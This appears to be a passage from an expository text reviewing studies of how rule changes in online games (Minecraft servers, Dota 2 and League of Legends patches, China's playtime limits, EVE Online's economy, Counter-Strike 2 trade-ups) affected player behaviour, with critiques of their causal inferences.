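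Frey and Sumner (2018), in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, used this variety to study which rules are associated with lasting communities. Between November 2014 and November 2016, their software contacted 370,000 server addresses several times a day and recorded the plugins installed and the anonymous IDs of the players present. They excluded about 220,000 disconnected servers, 70,000 that lasted less than a month and 75,000 that did not fully report their rules. They also excluded large professional servers, which are run for profit, leaving 5,216 communities.

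They measured success by a server's core group, the number of people who came back at least once a week for four consecutive weeks. Half of the communities lasted eight weeks or less. Only 35 percent of administrators ever attracted a core group larger than themselves, and fewer than 5 percent had a core group of more than four people.

Frey and Sumner described each server's rules in four ways and tested how each related to the size of the core group. They also allowed each relationship to vary with the maximum number of players the administrator had set.

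| Measure | Meaning | Relationship with core group size |
|---|---|---|
| Rule count | Number of governance plugins | More positive on larger servers |
| Rule scope | How many kinds of problem the rules address: bad behaviour, computing resources, game resources | More positive on larger servers, but only when tested without the other measures |
| Rule diversity | How many kinds of rule the server uses, such as rules for trade, communication or administrators' powers | Unclear alone; more negative on larger servers when tested with the other measures |
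| Rule specialisation | How unusual the plugins are among servers | None found |

Of the four measures, only rule count had a consistent result. Each time the maximum size doubled, an extra plugin was associated with a core group about 2 or 3 percent larger than it would have been at the smaller size. Scope and diversity overlap heavily with each other and with rule count, which is probably why their results change when one regression includes all four. Rules that conserved memory, processing power and bandwidth had a clearer association with success on larger servers than other kinds of rules did. This makes sense because the usual advice was to add a gigabyte of memory for every player.

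Frey and Sumner interpret these associations as effects of the rules. They argue that a server can't keep a large core group unless it has already dealt with vandalism and overload, because players can easily leave for another server. The argument is plausible, but it shows only that a large server needs some way to handle these problems, which could be a watchful administrator instead of another plugin. They acknowledge that, without random assignment, a server's success could also lead its administrator to add rules. A server with 50 regulars probably attracts more vandals than a server with four, which gives its administrator more reason to install protection. A charismatic or hard-working administrator might also attract players and install plugins, which would link plugins to success even if the plugins did nothing. Players on small servers may be friends or relatives who don't need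 software to keep each other in line, which would also make the link between plugins and success look stronger on large servers.

Frey and Sumner have less support for their conclusion about authority. They found that larger servers used more plugins that strengthened the administrator's powers, and they suggest that communities benefit from a strong administrator and that players prefer one. But they found no significant relationship between these plugins and the size of the core group, on large or small servers. The data are equally consistent with administrators of big servers wanting more control for their own convenience.

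Researchers could reduce some of this uncertainty without an experiment. The software recorded plugins and visitors several times a day, so the data could show whether a server's core group grew after a new plugin appeared or had already been growing. The published regressions compare different servers, not the same server before and after such a change.

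## Behaviour before and after a patch

An ordinary patch reaches every player at the same moment. Unlike an operator's randomised test, it leaves no players under the old rule to serve as a comparison group, so researchers need a substitute. The simplest is the same population a few days earlier. If its behaviour was steady for weeks and then jumps on patch day, the patch is the most likely cause, although researchers can't tell from the jump which of the patch's changes mattered.

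In a competitive game, the parts that a patch left alone usually don't make a good comparison group, because an unchanged character becomes stronger or weaker whenever its opponents change. A rule that applies only to some people, such as children, allows a better comparison, between those it covers and those it doesn't.

### Character choices in Dota 2

In Valve's Dota 2, two teams of five fight for 20 to 45 minutes. Before the match, each player picks one of more than 100 characters, and no two players can have the same one. Patches make some characters stronger (a "buff") and others weaker (a "nerf"). Every character is free, so players can switch on the day of a patch.

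Zhang and Keegan (2022), in *Characterizing disruptions in online gaming behavior following software patches*, studied 11 major patches released between May 2013 and June 2016. They counted how often players chose each character on each of the 30 days before and after a patch. They give the number of matches as 53 million in the abstract and 532 million in the methods section. The larger figure is right, since their counts for the separate patches add up to about 545 million. That total is higher than 532 million because the periods around the last two patches overlap by nearly two weeks, so some matches are counted twice.

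They compared the days in two ways. Cosine similarity measures how closely the mix of characters on one day matches the mix on another:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}},$$

where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the numbers of times players chose character $j$ on the two days. It equals 1 if every character has the same share on both days and 0 if no character appears on both. Zhang and Keegan compared each day with day 30 after the patch, by which time they expected players to have settled down.

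The Gini coefficient measures how unequally players spread their choices on a single day. With $n$ characters in order from least to most popular, it is

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,x_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i}.$$

It is 0 if players choose all characters equally often, and it approaches 1 if a few characters out of many get nearly all the choices.

Suppose a game has three characters and a patch strengthens the healer.

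| Day | Knight | Healer | Archer | Similarity to day 30 | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before patch | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.895 | 0.20 |
| Day after patch | 20 | 70 | 10 | 0.949 | 0.40 |
| Day 30 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 1 | 0.20 |

For the day before, the similarity is (50×30 + 30×50 + 20×20) / (√3,800 × √3,800) = 3,400/3,800, or 0.895. For the day after, the Gini coefficient is (−2×10 + 0×20 + 2×70) / (3×100), or 0.40. Players quickly switch to the healer, and some later switch back. Cosine similarity reflects the change in the favourite character, but the Gini coefficient returns to exactly its old value because it does not depend on which character is popular.

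### How large the disruption was

Zhang and Keegan report the distance from day 30, which is 1 minus the similarity. The median distance was 0.023 on the day before a patch and 0.040 on the day after. Both are smaller than the 0.105 and 0.051 in the invented example, but a few patches had much larger effects.

| Patch | Severity index | Distance, day before | Distance, day after | Gini, day before | Gini, day after |
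|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.80 (January 2014) | 0.59 | 0.020 | 0.187 | 0.318 | 0.386 |
| 6.84 (April 2015) | 0.96 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.410 | 0.383 |
| 6.86 (December 2015) | 1.00 | 0.045 | 0.110 | 0.393 | 0.440 |
| 6.87 (April 2016) | 0.90 | 0.185 | 0.180 | 0.400 | 0.415 |
| 6.88 (June 2016) | 0.54 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.416 | 0.413 |

After four of the 11 patches, including 6.80 and 6.86, players' choices the next day were further from the eventual pattern than before the patch. Players evidently tried things they later dropped. After the other seven, choices moved towards the eventual pattern at once or hardly moved.

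Players' choices of character became more concentrated after seven patches, but the median change in the Gini coefficient was only 0.004. Some of the large rise after patch 6.86 came from curiosity about a new character, Arc Warden, which became the most popular choice the next day. The coefficient on the day before a patch rose slowly from 0.274 in May 2013 to 0.416 three years later, a larger increase than the one after any single patch.

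Zhang and Keegan call the disruption temporary but don't say how many days it lasted. Cosine similarity can't show this here, because each day is compared with day 30, so the similarity has to reach 1 on day 30 whatever players do. Even if their choices drifted at a steady rate for a year, the curve would climb to 1 as if the population were settling down. The Gini coefficient doesn't have this problem, and Zhang and Keegan report that it stabilised too. Comparing each day with the one before, or extending the period to 60 days, would be a better test.

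### Does a bigger patch cause a bigger disruption?

To answer this, Zhang and Keegan built a patch severity index. They sorted the changes in each patch into seven categories and asked 449 players to divide 100 points among the categories according to how much each affected their play. The median answers became the weights: 25 for characters, 15 for items, 5 for computer-controlled creatures, and 10 each for the economy, experience points, the map and everything else. For the most and least severe patches, the sums are

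$$\text{6.86: } 25(89)+15(53)+10(1)+10(47)+5(11)+10(11)=3{,}665$$

$$\text{6.88: } 25(75)+15(7)=1{,}980.$$

Dividing by the largest sum gives 6.86 an index of 1.00 and 6.88 an index of 0.54.

Zhang and Keegan found that more severe patches tended to coincide with larger changes, but the evidence is weaker than their abstract suggests. All four correlations were positive, between 0.29 and 0.54, but none was significant at the 5 percent level. The hundreds of millions of matches in the data don't help much here, because there were only 11 patches.

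The strongest correlation (p = 0.083) was between severity and lasting change, meaning the distance between behaviour on the day before the patch and on day 30. Patch 6.87 weakens it considerably. That patch altered the procedure for picking and banning characters, to which the index gives little weight. Without it, the published figures for the other ten patches give a correlation of about 0.80. Excluding a patch after seeing the results can mislead, so somebody should check the higher correlation on later patches before relying on it.

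The survey helps to explain the rush to changed characters. Only 14 percent of respondents said they normally picked whichever character seemed strongest, but 44 percent said they did so after a patch. Nearly all of them looked for information on the day a patch came out. The average player probably reacts more slowly, because the respondents were enthusiasts. Zhang and Keegan recruited them through Reddit, Twitter and Discord, and 89 percent had played for more than 1,000 hours.

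Anticipation of patches is a fairly small problem in this design. Players speculate about patches and lobby for changes, but they can't use a stronger character before it exists, and their choices were stable before nine of the 11 patches. Other events are a bigger problem. Choices also shifted when many regions ran out of servers about 25 days after patch 6.79, and again around a major tournament. Zhang and Keegan acknowledge that these shifts look much like those after patches.

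Separating the effects of individual changes within a patch is harder still, because each of these patches made between 82 and 212 changes. Yang (2026) had the same difficulty in *When AI Deceives*, which studies 54 updates to the role-playing game Baldur's Gate 3. Reviews seemed to improve when an update contained a lot of deceptive design, such as characters who betray the player, but Yang attributes most of this to new content in the same updates.

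### Buffs, nerfs and win rates in League of Legends

In *On the Impact of Software Patching on Gameplay*, Claypool, Kica and colleagues (2017) classified more than 7,700 changes in over 160 patches to Riot Games' League of Legends and analysed them alongside data from 465,000 games. Riot made about two gameplay changes per day on average, roughly ten times its rate of bug fixes. Most characters won close to 50 percent of their games, which Claypool and colleagues attribute partly to the patches.

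*Nerfs, Buffs and Bugs*, an earlier conference paper by the same team (Kica, La Manna and colleagues), reports that characters with win rates further from 50 percent received more changes. The team interprets this as Riot correcting characters that were too strong or too weak. But they measured win rates after each patch, so the same pattern would appear if the changes themselves had pushed characters away from 50 percent.

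Riot's later rules make the team's interpretation more plausible. According to Riot Games' *Life of a Patch*, a character qualifies for a nerf at the average level of play when its win rate exceeds 54.5 percent, or a lower figure if players often ban it. A win rate below 49 percent qualifies the character for a buff. These rules complicate before-and-after studies because an unusually high win rate may fall even without a nerf, as opponents learn to beat the character. A simple comparison would attribute the whole fall to the nerf. Comparing the nerfed character with similar ones that narrowly missed the threshold would help, although the nerf may also change their win rates because they meet that character in matches.

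The number of buffs doesn't reliably predict the result either. The character Urgot received eight buffs in one patch, and his win rate dropped by 29.5 percent. Kica and colleagues suggest that the buffs attracted players inexperienced with a difficult character, since the share of games featuring him doubled from 0.5 to 1 percent. That may well be true, but the sample is tiny. If the games were spread evenly over the roughly 45 patches with game data, Urgot appeared in about 50 games before the patch and 100 after it. Even if the drop was 29.5 percentage points, chance could produce a few swings that large among thousands of combinations of character and patch. Another character, Kalista, received three clear nerfs and won more often. The team's best guess is that Riot had strengthened fighters that were good at killing Kalista's rivals but not Kalista herself.

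### Different effects on different players

An average can hide opposite effects on different people. Economists and statisticians call such differences heterogeneous treatment effects. He, Burghardt and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Software Patches in a Multiplayer Online Battle Arena Game*, looked for them in 437,000 League of Legends matches played under 62 patches by 1.2 million people. They treated matches just before a patch as the comparison group and matches just after it as the treated group, and estimated

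$$\tau(x)=E\left[Y_i(w_{t+1})-Y_i(w_t)\mid X_i=x\right].$$

Here $Y_i(w_t)$ is the outcome of match $i$ under version $w_t$ of the game, such as a win or a player's kill count, and $X_i$ describes the match and its players. The conditional average treatment effect is the new version's average effect on the outcomes of matches with characteristics $x$. Nobody can play the same match under both versions, so the estimate compares similar matches from before and after the patch.

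To find the groups, He and colleagues used causal trees. The algorithm tries many yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain character is on the team. It keeps the question that best separates matches by the patch's estimated effect, then repeats the search within each group. The resulting groups differ in how much the patch helped or hurt the team, whereas an ordinary decision tree would separate winners from losers.

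Patch 4.12 made a character named Lucian much stronger, and teams that included him won about 5 percent more often afterwards. Among teams with Lucian but without a character called Rengar, adding Nami was associated with a much larger gain of 23 percent, although the patch had not changed Nami. The patch thus seems to have strengthened the pairing of Lucian and Nami as well as Lucian himself.

For individual players, He and colleagues measured kills per match. Patch 4.20 raised the average by 0.5 and patch 6.9 by more than 0.4, while most other patches had far smaller effects. The team then built 1,550 decision trees, one for each combination of a patch and one of 25 popular characters, and compared the patch's effects on the two sides of each split. Players with a strong record of kills tended to gain more from patches, and those who died often to gain less. The team concludes that patches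 widened the gap between strong and weak players, although Riot uses them to make the game more balanced.

This conclusion is too firm. The paper reports p-values slightly above 0.05 for both patterns. Whether the gap between players grows can also depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If a patch raises everyone's kills by 10 percent, a player who averaged 8 gains 0.8 and a player who averaged 4 gains 0.4. The difference grows from 4 to 4.4, but the stronger player still gets twice as many kills. Riot may also have undone some of its own effects, since strong players' gains in patch 4.20 were followed by relatively large losses in 4.21.

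Only one characteristic, the time since a player's previous match, made a significant difference. Players who had taken longer breaks did better after patches. He and colleagues suspect that tired players adapt poorly, but people who play one match after another may differ from the rest in other ways.

The design handles timing less well than the Dota 2 study. The sixty-two patches came about every two weeks over roughly two and a half years, so the period before one patch is also the period after another, when players may still have been adjusting. Players also switch characters after a patch, which changes who is in each group. He and colleagues concede that they can't rule out this selection, and they call for controlled experiments.

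### China's limits on playing time

In the Dota 2 and League of Legends studies, players adapted to changes the operator made to the game. China's government instead tried to limit how long children play. From 1 November 2019, it required online games to stop people under 18 from playing for more than 1.5 hours a day, or 3 hours on public holidays, and from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Each company's software was supposed to enforce the rule by checking players' identities and logging children out.

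In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) examined the 11 weeks on either side of that date. Unity Technologies, whose software many developers use to build games, supplied records of 7.04 billion hours of play in China from about 2.5 billion profiles. A profile covers one player in one game, so a person who plays three games has three profiles. Zendle and colleagues counted a profile's week as heavy if it included at least 6 days with at least 4 hours of play each.

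Heavy play rose from 0.77 to 0.88 percent of weekly profiles. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of heavy play after the rule by the odds before it, was 1.14. Zendle and colleagues had said in advance that they would treat only a ratio of 2.0 as practically important, so they don't claim that the rule backfired. Several other countries, including Belgium, Russia and Sweden, had larger increases over the same weeks without China's rule. In a separate analysis that followed 10,000 profiles through all 22 weeks, the odds of heavy play rose by 25 percent. Play didn't fall after a stricter rule in September 2021 either.

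Anticipation can't easily explain why Zendle and colleagues found no drop in heavy play after the rule. Play across the 10,000 profiles had been getting less heavy week by week, which might have been an early response to the rule, but they found the same decline in 2017, when no rule was coming. People probably tire of a game. Holidays can't explain the result either, because there were six public holidays before the rule and only one after it, which should have made a drop easier to find.

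The presence of adults is a much more serious problem. The records contain no ages, so even a completely successful rule could easily have had no visible effect in these data. The gaming company Tencent reported that minors accounted for only 6.4 percent of playing time on its games in China in September 2020. If minors also made up 6.4 percent of heavy profiles in Unity's data, and the rule ended all heavy play among them, heavy play would have dropped from 0.77 to 0.72 percent, an odds ratio of about 0.94. Individual weeks differed by far more than that. For the rule to halve the odds, which is the equivalent of the team's threshold in the other direction, minors would have had to account for about half of all heavy profiles. Tencent's figure comes from different games and from after the rule began, so the true share may have been higher, but it would have to be several times higher to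 change the conclusion.

Zendle and colleagues still think an ineffective rule is the most plausible explanation, and they discuss two ways it could have failed. Children may have borrowed adults' accounts or used a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. The 10,000 profiles included players who appeared to leave China after the rule, and heavy play didn't fall in that group. New installations fell, so there was no rush to open new accounts, although a child who borrows a parent's account doesn't need one. Enforcement may also have been weak, because Unity's data come mainly from small developers, which have fewer resources for checking identities than a company like Tencent. Children might also have moved from the large companies' games to those of small developers.

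### Later evidence that separates minors from adults

Later research on the 2021 rule found a clearer effect. That rule banned online gaming for minors except between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) used a national survey that recorded people's ages and found "substantial but incomplete compliance". It mainly used a difference-in-differences method, comparing changes between the 2020 and 2022 surveys for high-school students under 18 with changes for those aged 18 or 19. Minors' internet use fell by about 56 minutes a day relative to the adults', from an average of 259 minutes before the rule. The share who played games fell by 10 to 11 percentage points, from 58 percent. Wang found no measurable improvement in studying, grades or health.

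This design accounts for the adults in the sample by using them as the comparison group. But fewer than 1,000 people of high-school age answered each survey, and they reported their own behaviour, which minors have a reason to understate when play is forbidden. Among all 16-to-19-year-olds, including those outside high school, the fall in the share who played was small and not significant. The 2019 limits were already in force, so the result measures the effect of tightening an existing rule. Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, criticised another survey for leaving out these earlier limits.

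The survey by Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2024) covered 430 adolescents who had regularly played online games for more than two hours a day before the 2021 rule, when the 2019 rule limited play to an hour and a half on most days. Some of them may have stayed within the limit by dividing their time among different companies' games, because each company monitored only its own players. The survey still suggests that some minors were evading the 2019 rule, as Zendle and colleagues suspected. Evasion continued after 2021. Wang cites reports that about a third of minors used their parents' accounts, and according to The China Project's *After video game ban, Chinese kids turn to Douyin and livestreaming gamers*, online sellers rented out adult accounts for as little as 33 yuan (about $5) for two hours.

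App revenue also points to partial compliance. In Wang's *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, estimated revenue from iPhone and iPad games that Apple rated suitable for ages 9 and up fell by about 12 percent relative to non-game apps after the 2021 rule. Revenue from games rated 12 and up fell by an insignificant 3 percent. The government announced the rule only two days before it took effect, so companies and players had almost no time to react beforehand. But children who stop playing games may spend their time and money on other apps, including those in the comparison group. Revenue from book apps rose by about 23 percent relative to apps such as work tools, so some of the 12 percent gap may reflect gains by non-game apps instead of losses by games.

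## Economic records from EVE Online and Counter-Strike 2

China's 2021 limits on playing time did not apply to adults, so researchers could use them as a comparison group. EVE Online rarely offers such a group because nearly all its players outside China share one world on one server, and most rule changes reach them at the same time. However, its operator publishes unusually full accounts of the game's economy.

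EVE Online players build almost all the game's ships and equipment and sell them to one another. The game's Icelandic operator, CCP Games, hired the academic economist Eyjólfur Guðmundsson in 2007 to study this economy. In 2015, an employee known as CCP Quant launched the monthly economic reports. *How a virtual space battle lost gamers £400,000* (Clarkson, 2026) reports that the company, now called Fenris Creations, hired a former economist from Iceland's central bank in 2025 to oversee the game's finances.

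One of the largest sources of ISK is the bounties the software pays players for destroying computer-controlled pirates. Much of this hunting, and much of the mining, happens in null-sec, the lawless regions that player alliances fight to control.

### Where the money goes

The reports count ISK as part of the money supply only if it belongs to a player corporation or to an account that has logged in recently. The supply therefore changes when players come and go, as well as when the software creates or destroys money:

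$$\Delta M = F - S + A.$$

Here $\Delta M$ is the change in the money supply, $F$ is the ISK from sources and $S$ is the ISK that sinks destroy. $A$, the "active ISK delta", is the ISK that returning players bring back minus the ISK that departing players take with them, and it also includes corrections by the operator's staff.

In July 2025, $A$ was larger than all the sinks combined. The Nosy Gamer's *A Look At The Active ISK Delta In July 2025* (2025), a post on a long-running player blog, puts the net loss from inactive accounts at 130.2 trillion ISK, 5.7 trillion more than the sinks removed. Sinks therefore removed 124.5 trillion. The loss from inactive accounts was 5.2 percent of the money supply, which was therefore about 2,504 trillion. The supply fell by 4.3 percent in total, or about 108 trillion, so sources added about 147 trillion.

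| Flow in July 2025 | Trillion ISK |
|---|---|
| Sources | about +147 |
| Sinks | −124.5 |
| Inactive and returning accounts | −130.2 |
| Change in money supply | about −108 |

Because the percentages are rounded, sources could have been anywhere from 145 to 149 trillion, but even at the low end the software created more money than it destroyed. The supply would have grown by about 0.9 percent if no players had come or gone, so an analyst who saw only the falling total might wrongly conclude that the sinks were too strong.

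It is less clear when those players left. The Nosy Gamer's *Changes Are Coming To EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report* (2025) reports that a member of the game's elected player council said accounts become inactive after 90 days without a login, not the 30 days the blogger had long assumed. If that is right, the ISK that disappeared in July belonged to people who had stopped playing in about April.

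The reports also contain mistakes. The official chart for November 2025 showed the supply falling by 4 percent to 2,379.4 trillion ISK, although logins had risen by about a fifth after an expansion. The Nosy Gamer (2025) checked the raw file and found 2,614.5 trillion, a rise of 5.5 percent. For three months, the chart had used the 30 August figure as its end-of-month figure.

### The 2019 blackout

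Until July 2019, a chat window in null-sec automatically listed every pilot in the same star system. A miner who saw a stranger's name could flee before the stranger arrived. On 12 July, CCP changed the list to show only pilots who had posted a message, as in another part of the game. In *48 Hour Warning*, CCP Falcon (2019) gave no end date for the change.

PC Gamer's *After 2 months of dangerous surprises, EVE Online is calming down* reports that the chief executive, Hilmar Veigar Pétursson, thought the game had become stale and wanted bold experiments. He also complained that too much ISK was entering the economy. Without the list, mining and hunting pirates became riskier, so CCP could expect less of both. The effect on combat was harder to predict, because attackers could approach unseen but had lost their list of targets.

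Players did most of the public analysis, and several had an interest in the result. *Blackout! CHAOS! MER July 2019!* (2019) was published by INN, a news site tied to the Imperium, a bloc of alliances based in null-sec. INN also published *It's the Economy, stupid* (2019) by Rhivre, a market trader, and *Two Months of "Chaos"* (2019) by Arrendis, who had argued from the start that the blackout wouldn't fix the game.

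The Nosy Gamer's *EVE Online's Stormy 3rd Quarter* (2019) has the longest set of figures. All three of these null-sec measures were already falling before the blackout.

| Null-sec activity | First half of 2019 | June to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounties | −24.2% | −73.2% |
| Value of ore mined | −15.9% | −59.4% |
| Computer-controlled ships destroyed | −38.1% | −60.3% |

Rhivre suggested that the blackout might only have slightly accelerated an existing decline in bounties. Across the whole game, bounties had dropped from 83 trillion ISK in January to 48 trillion just before the blackout. If that 42 percent drop took five months and continued at the same rate, bounties would have fallen another 28 percent by September. The actual fall in null-sec was far larger, so the earlier trend can't explain most of it.

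The trouble is that CCP and others changed a lot more than the list that summer.

| Date in 2019 | Event | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July to 26 August | Free skill points for logging in and for hunting | Logins, which could drop when the rewards ended |
| 25 July | Redesign of a ship that players used for unattended hunting | Bounties |
| 1 August | Maximum sales tax raised from 2 to 5 percent | Trade |
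| August | CCP banned 4,369 accounts for botting | Bounties, mining, logins |
| 26 August | World of Warcraft Classic opened | Logins and all other activity |
| 10 September | New limits on the beacons that large ships need for long jumps | Mining and combat |

The blackout very probably caused most of the initial fall in bounties. According to INN, they fell by 1.3 trillion ISK a day when the blackout began, then recovered to about 1 trillion a day below their earlier level. Bounties in high- and low-security space, where the list still worked, stayed about the same. A loss of 1 trillion a day over the 20 days left in July comes to 20 trillion. This is close to the drop of about 18 trillion in the gap between sources and sinks, from 21 trillion in June to just over 3 trillion in July.

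The total value of mining, by contrast, rose from 36 trillion ISK in June to 50 trillion in July. About a quarter of the increase came from Delve, the Imperium's home region, where players had just returned from a month-long campaign. INN suggested that mining held up because many null-sec miners used the Rorqual, a large ship with a strong emergency defence. By September mining had fallen sharply, but that month the major alliances withdrew many of their Rorquals for a few weeks to test the new beacon rules. The blackout may have contributed to the 59.4 percent fall, but these figures don't isolate its effect.

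The danger did not produce a lasting rise in destruction either. Players destroyed ships and equipment worth 37.6 trillion ISK in June and 40.2 trillion in July. The August total was 33.2 trillion, but four days were missing from the data. Arrendis filled them with the average for the other days and got 38.1 trillion, almost the same as June. Attackers did find some new targets. Losses of excavators, which are expensive mining drones, rose from 225 in June to 1,744 in July. But players lost 22.6 percent fewer ships per day in null-sec in September than in June, perhaps because fewer people were out in space to attack.

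The effects also varied between groups. In Providence, a region of smaller and less regimented groups, bounties fell from 800 billion ISK before the changes to 71 billion in August. Arrendis argued that the big blocs had survived largely intact because they could protect their members. The argument suited a site tied to one of those blocs, since it made the blackout look like a policy that hurt weaker groups. The regional figures partly support it, but wars had moved whole alliances between regions that summer, making other comparisons less reliable.

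### Bots or people?

The average number of accounts online at once fell from about 21,000 in June to 18,000 between mid-August and mid-September. Many players blamed the blackout, while others thought the number fell because CCP had removed bots, programs that play in place of a person.

Both sides could cite the security reports. CCP banned 4,369 accounts for botting in August, against 777 in July and an average of 2,074 a month in the first half of the year. If each of the 4,369 had been online for 12 hours a day and none had been replaced, the average number of accounts online would have dropped by about 2,200, which is most of the 3,000 decline. But bot farms treat bans as a business cost and open new accounts. If they replaced the banned accounts within a day or two, the bans would hardly have affected the average.

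Arrendis compared the number of accounts online at different times of day, since bots can run around the clock while people gather in the evening. Weekly peaks had fallen by more than 6,000 accounts and the quietest hours by about 3,000, so at least some of the accounts missing at the peak were probably human players. The method is sensible, but the figures are rough. The estimate for the quiet hours is the midpoint between about 15,000 and an unusually low count the day after the September patch.

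The bans can't explain the sudden drop in bounties in July, when CCP banned fewer bots than usual. But the drop could still have come largely from bots. A bot can read a list of names to decide when to flee, so the blackout may have stopped bots from working without any bans. EVE Online's *Monthly Security Report* (2019) for August attributes a "massive" fall in the ISK that suspected bots earned to the blackout and stricter enforcement together. It does not separate their effects, and nobody outside the company could calculate how much income honest players had lost.

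Sources disagreed even on whether the player count had risen or fallen. Pétursson said in late July that daily and monthly active users were at their highest in five years, while The Nosy Gamer's *Another Look At Blackout Maps* (2019) found that average logins had fallen from 22,000 to 20,000. Both could be right if more accounts were logging in for less time. For example, 132,000 accounts logging in for four hours a day would put an average of 22,000 online at once, while 160,000 logging in for three hours would put 20,000 online. Free skill points could easily attract people for short visits.

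The 9 percent fall in the money supply from July to September is weaker evidence than it seems that players left because of the blackout. If an account counted as active for 90 days, a player who quit on 12 July would have stayed in the figures until 10 October.

The trade figures are somewhat more informative because Rhivre compared them with those from the previous summer. The value of goods traded fell by 157 trillion ISK between July and August 2019, compared with a fall of 47 trillion, or 5 percent, a year earlier. It also fell in most regions, including many that had kept their lists. This could mean customers had left the game entirely, but the higher sales tax took effect in the same month.

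CCP restored the list on 16 September, after 66 days. In *Nullsec Blackout Concludes!*, CCP Falcon (2019) said the company had learned a great deal about players' behaviour and ability to adapt, but gave no figures. Pétursson said the blackout had always been temporary, while many players thought CCP had given in. Revenue fell by only 2 percent that quarter, which is little evidence for either account. CCP would have learned more by switching off the list in a random half of null-sec's regions, although miners and attackers could have moved between the two halves.

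### Bounties that respond to crowding

In late 2020 CCP tried a more targeted rule, the dynamic bounty system, which gives each null-sec star system its own bounty multiplier. The multiplier falls when players destroy a lot of pirates there and recovers when they hunt less or lose ships. CCP wanted to reward risk and encourage hunters to spread out.

To illustrate the incentive, suppose a hunter normally earns 100 million ISK an hour, and the multiplier is 120 percent minus 2 percentage points for every hunter in the system. With thirty hunters in one system, the multiplier is 60 percent and each hunter earns 60 million an hour. If half of them move to an empty system next door, the multiplier is 90 percent in both systems and each hunter earns 90 million.

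But the move also raises the ISK created each hour from 1.8 billion to 2.7 billion. A rule that pays less in crowded places won't necessarily reduce the total money supply, because players who spread out avoid the lower payouts. The hunters may also prefer to stay, since thirty people in one place can defend each other more easily, and some will accept 60 million an hour in exchange for safety.

The feedback makes the records harder to interpret because heavy hunting lowers the multiplier, so the busiest systems tend to have the lowest pay. An analyst who compared systems without allowing for this could wrongly conclude that lower pay attracts hunters. It would be better to follow the same players after a change in the formula itself.

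The same overhaul sent part of each bounty to a local bank that other players could rob. In February 2021, EVE Online's report added payments from these banks to one of its main bounty series. If figures from before and after that revision are joined, an apparent change in hunting may reflect the new accounting instead.

### Scarcity and its long aftermath

During 2020 CCP also cut the amount of ore in space and moved some minerals out of regions that had been self-sufficient. The company argued that abundance had made players complacent, and that shortages would give them reasons to trade and fight. It described the shortage as temporary.

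The two aims can conflict. If ore becomes scarce, alliances have more reason to fight over a good mining site, but ships also cost more to replace, so their owners have more reason to keep them docked. Players who built up stockpiles when ore was plentiful are better off than newcomers, who have to buy at the new prices. An overhaul in April 2021 strengthened this effect by requiring more materials and components for the largest ships.

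In December 2021 CCP partly reversed the policy. It increased the supply of ore but added a rule that makes some mining equipment waste part of what it digs. In October 2024 EVE Online's mineral price index reached a record of 287, while its ship price index had fallen by about 4.5 percent in a year.

Yearly login averages can't show whether scarcity drove people away. The average reached a low of 18,187 accounts in 2022, according to The Nosy Gamer's *EVE Online's December 2025 Monthly Economic Report* (2026), which fits the view of players who blamed the policy. But the pandemic had brought people to games in 2020, and a huge war between alliances had occupied much of null-sec until August 2021. CCP also raised the standard monthly subscription from $14.99 to $19.99 in May 2022. Each of these could also have reduced logins in 2022.

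### Cheaper minerals in 2025 and 2026

Mineral prices began to fall after a large update in March 2025. EVE Online reported that in the year to February 2026, prices fell by about 52 percent for minerals, 21 percent for ships and 13 percent for modules (ship equipment). Ship prices should fall by less than mineral prices because minerals are only one of the costs of building a ship. If nothing else had changed and builders had passed on the whole saving, minerals would have made up about 40 percent of the price of a ship (21/52).

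Falling demand is an unlikely explanation. The Nosy Gamer's *A Different Look At EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report For January 2026* (2026) notes that about 15 percent more accounts were online that month than a year earlier. Mining had increased after an expansion in late 2025, which suggests that supply grew faster than demand. EVE Online reported that the mineral index rose by 9 percent in April 2026, when mining fell and two large battles raised destruction.

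EVE Online switched its mining and destruction charts to fixed prices in September 2025, so that they show only changes in quantity. Older figures are now difficult to compare with new ones. Under the old method, a 52 percent fall in prices could have made steady ore output appear to halve.

Monthly totals can mislead because months differ in length. EVE Online players spent 777.3 trillion ISK in February 2026, 7.6 percent less than in January, but February was three days shorter. The Nosy Gamer's *EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report For February 2026* (2026) adjusts for this and finds that daily spending rose by 2.3 percent, even though average logins fell by 6.4 percent. The blogger attributes this to casual players leaving after a winter event while more committed players stayed.

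By early August, an average of about 23,000 accounts were online at once. The Nosy Gamer's *Flying Solo In EVE* (2026) reported that the 30-day average was 2,000 higher than in both 2024 and 2025. Cheaper ships may have contributed to the increase, but the expansions and events may have too.

### Five red items for a knife

Counter-Strike 2, a shooter made by Valve, gives a much clearer example of a price responding to a rule. Players collect "skins", finishes that change how a weapon looks but not how it works. They get many of them by paying to open sealed cases, and sell them on Valve's marketplace for store credit or on outside sites for cash. The rarest items in the cases are knives and gloves. The next grade down is called Covert and is marked in red.

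Counter-Strike 2 players could exchange ten items of one grade for one item of the next grade up, but they could not exchange Covert items this way. On 22 October 2025, Valve began letting players exchange five Covert items for a random knife or pair of gloves from a collection that matched one of the five.

According to the odds published for the Chinese version of the game, a case contains a Covert item 0.64 percent of the time and a knife or gloves 0.26 percent of the time. Ten thousand cases therefore yield about 64 Covert items and 26 knives or gloves. If players exchanged all 64 Covert items, they would get almost 13 more knives or gloves, an increase of about half. They could add still more by trading up lower grades first.

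The rule also tied two prices together. If $K$ is the average value of the possible knives and gloves, $C$ is the price of a Covert item and $f$ is the seller's fee, the exchange makes a profit on average when

$$(1-f)K > 5C.$$

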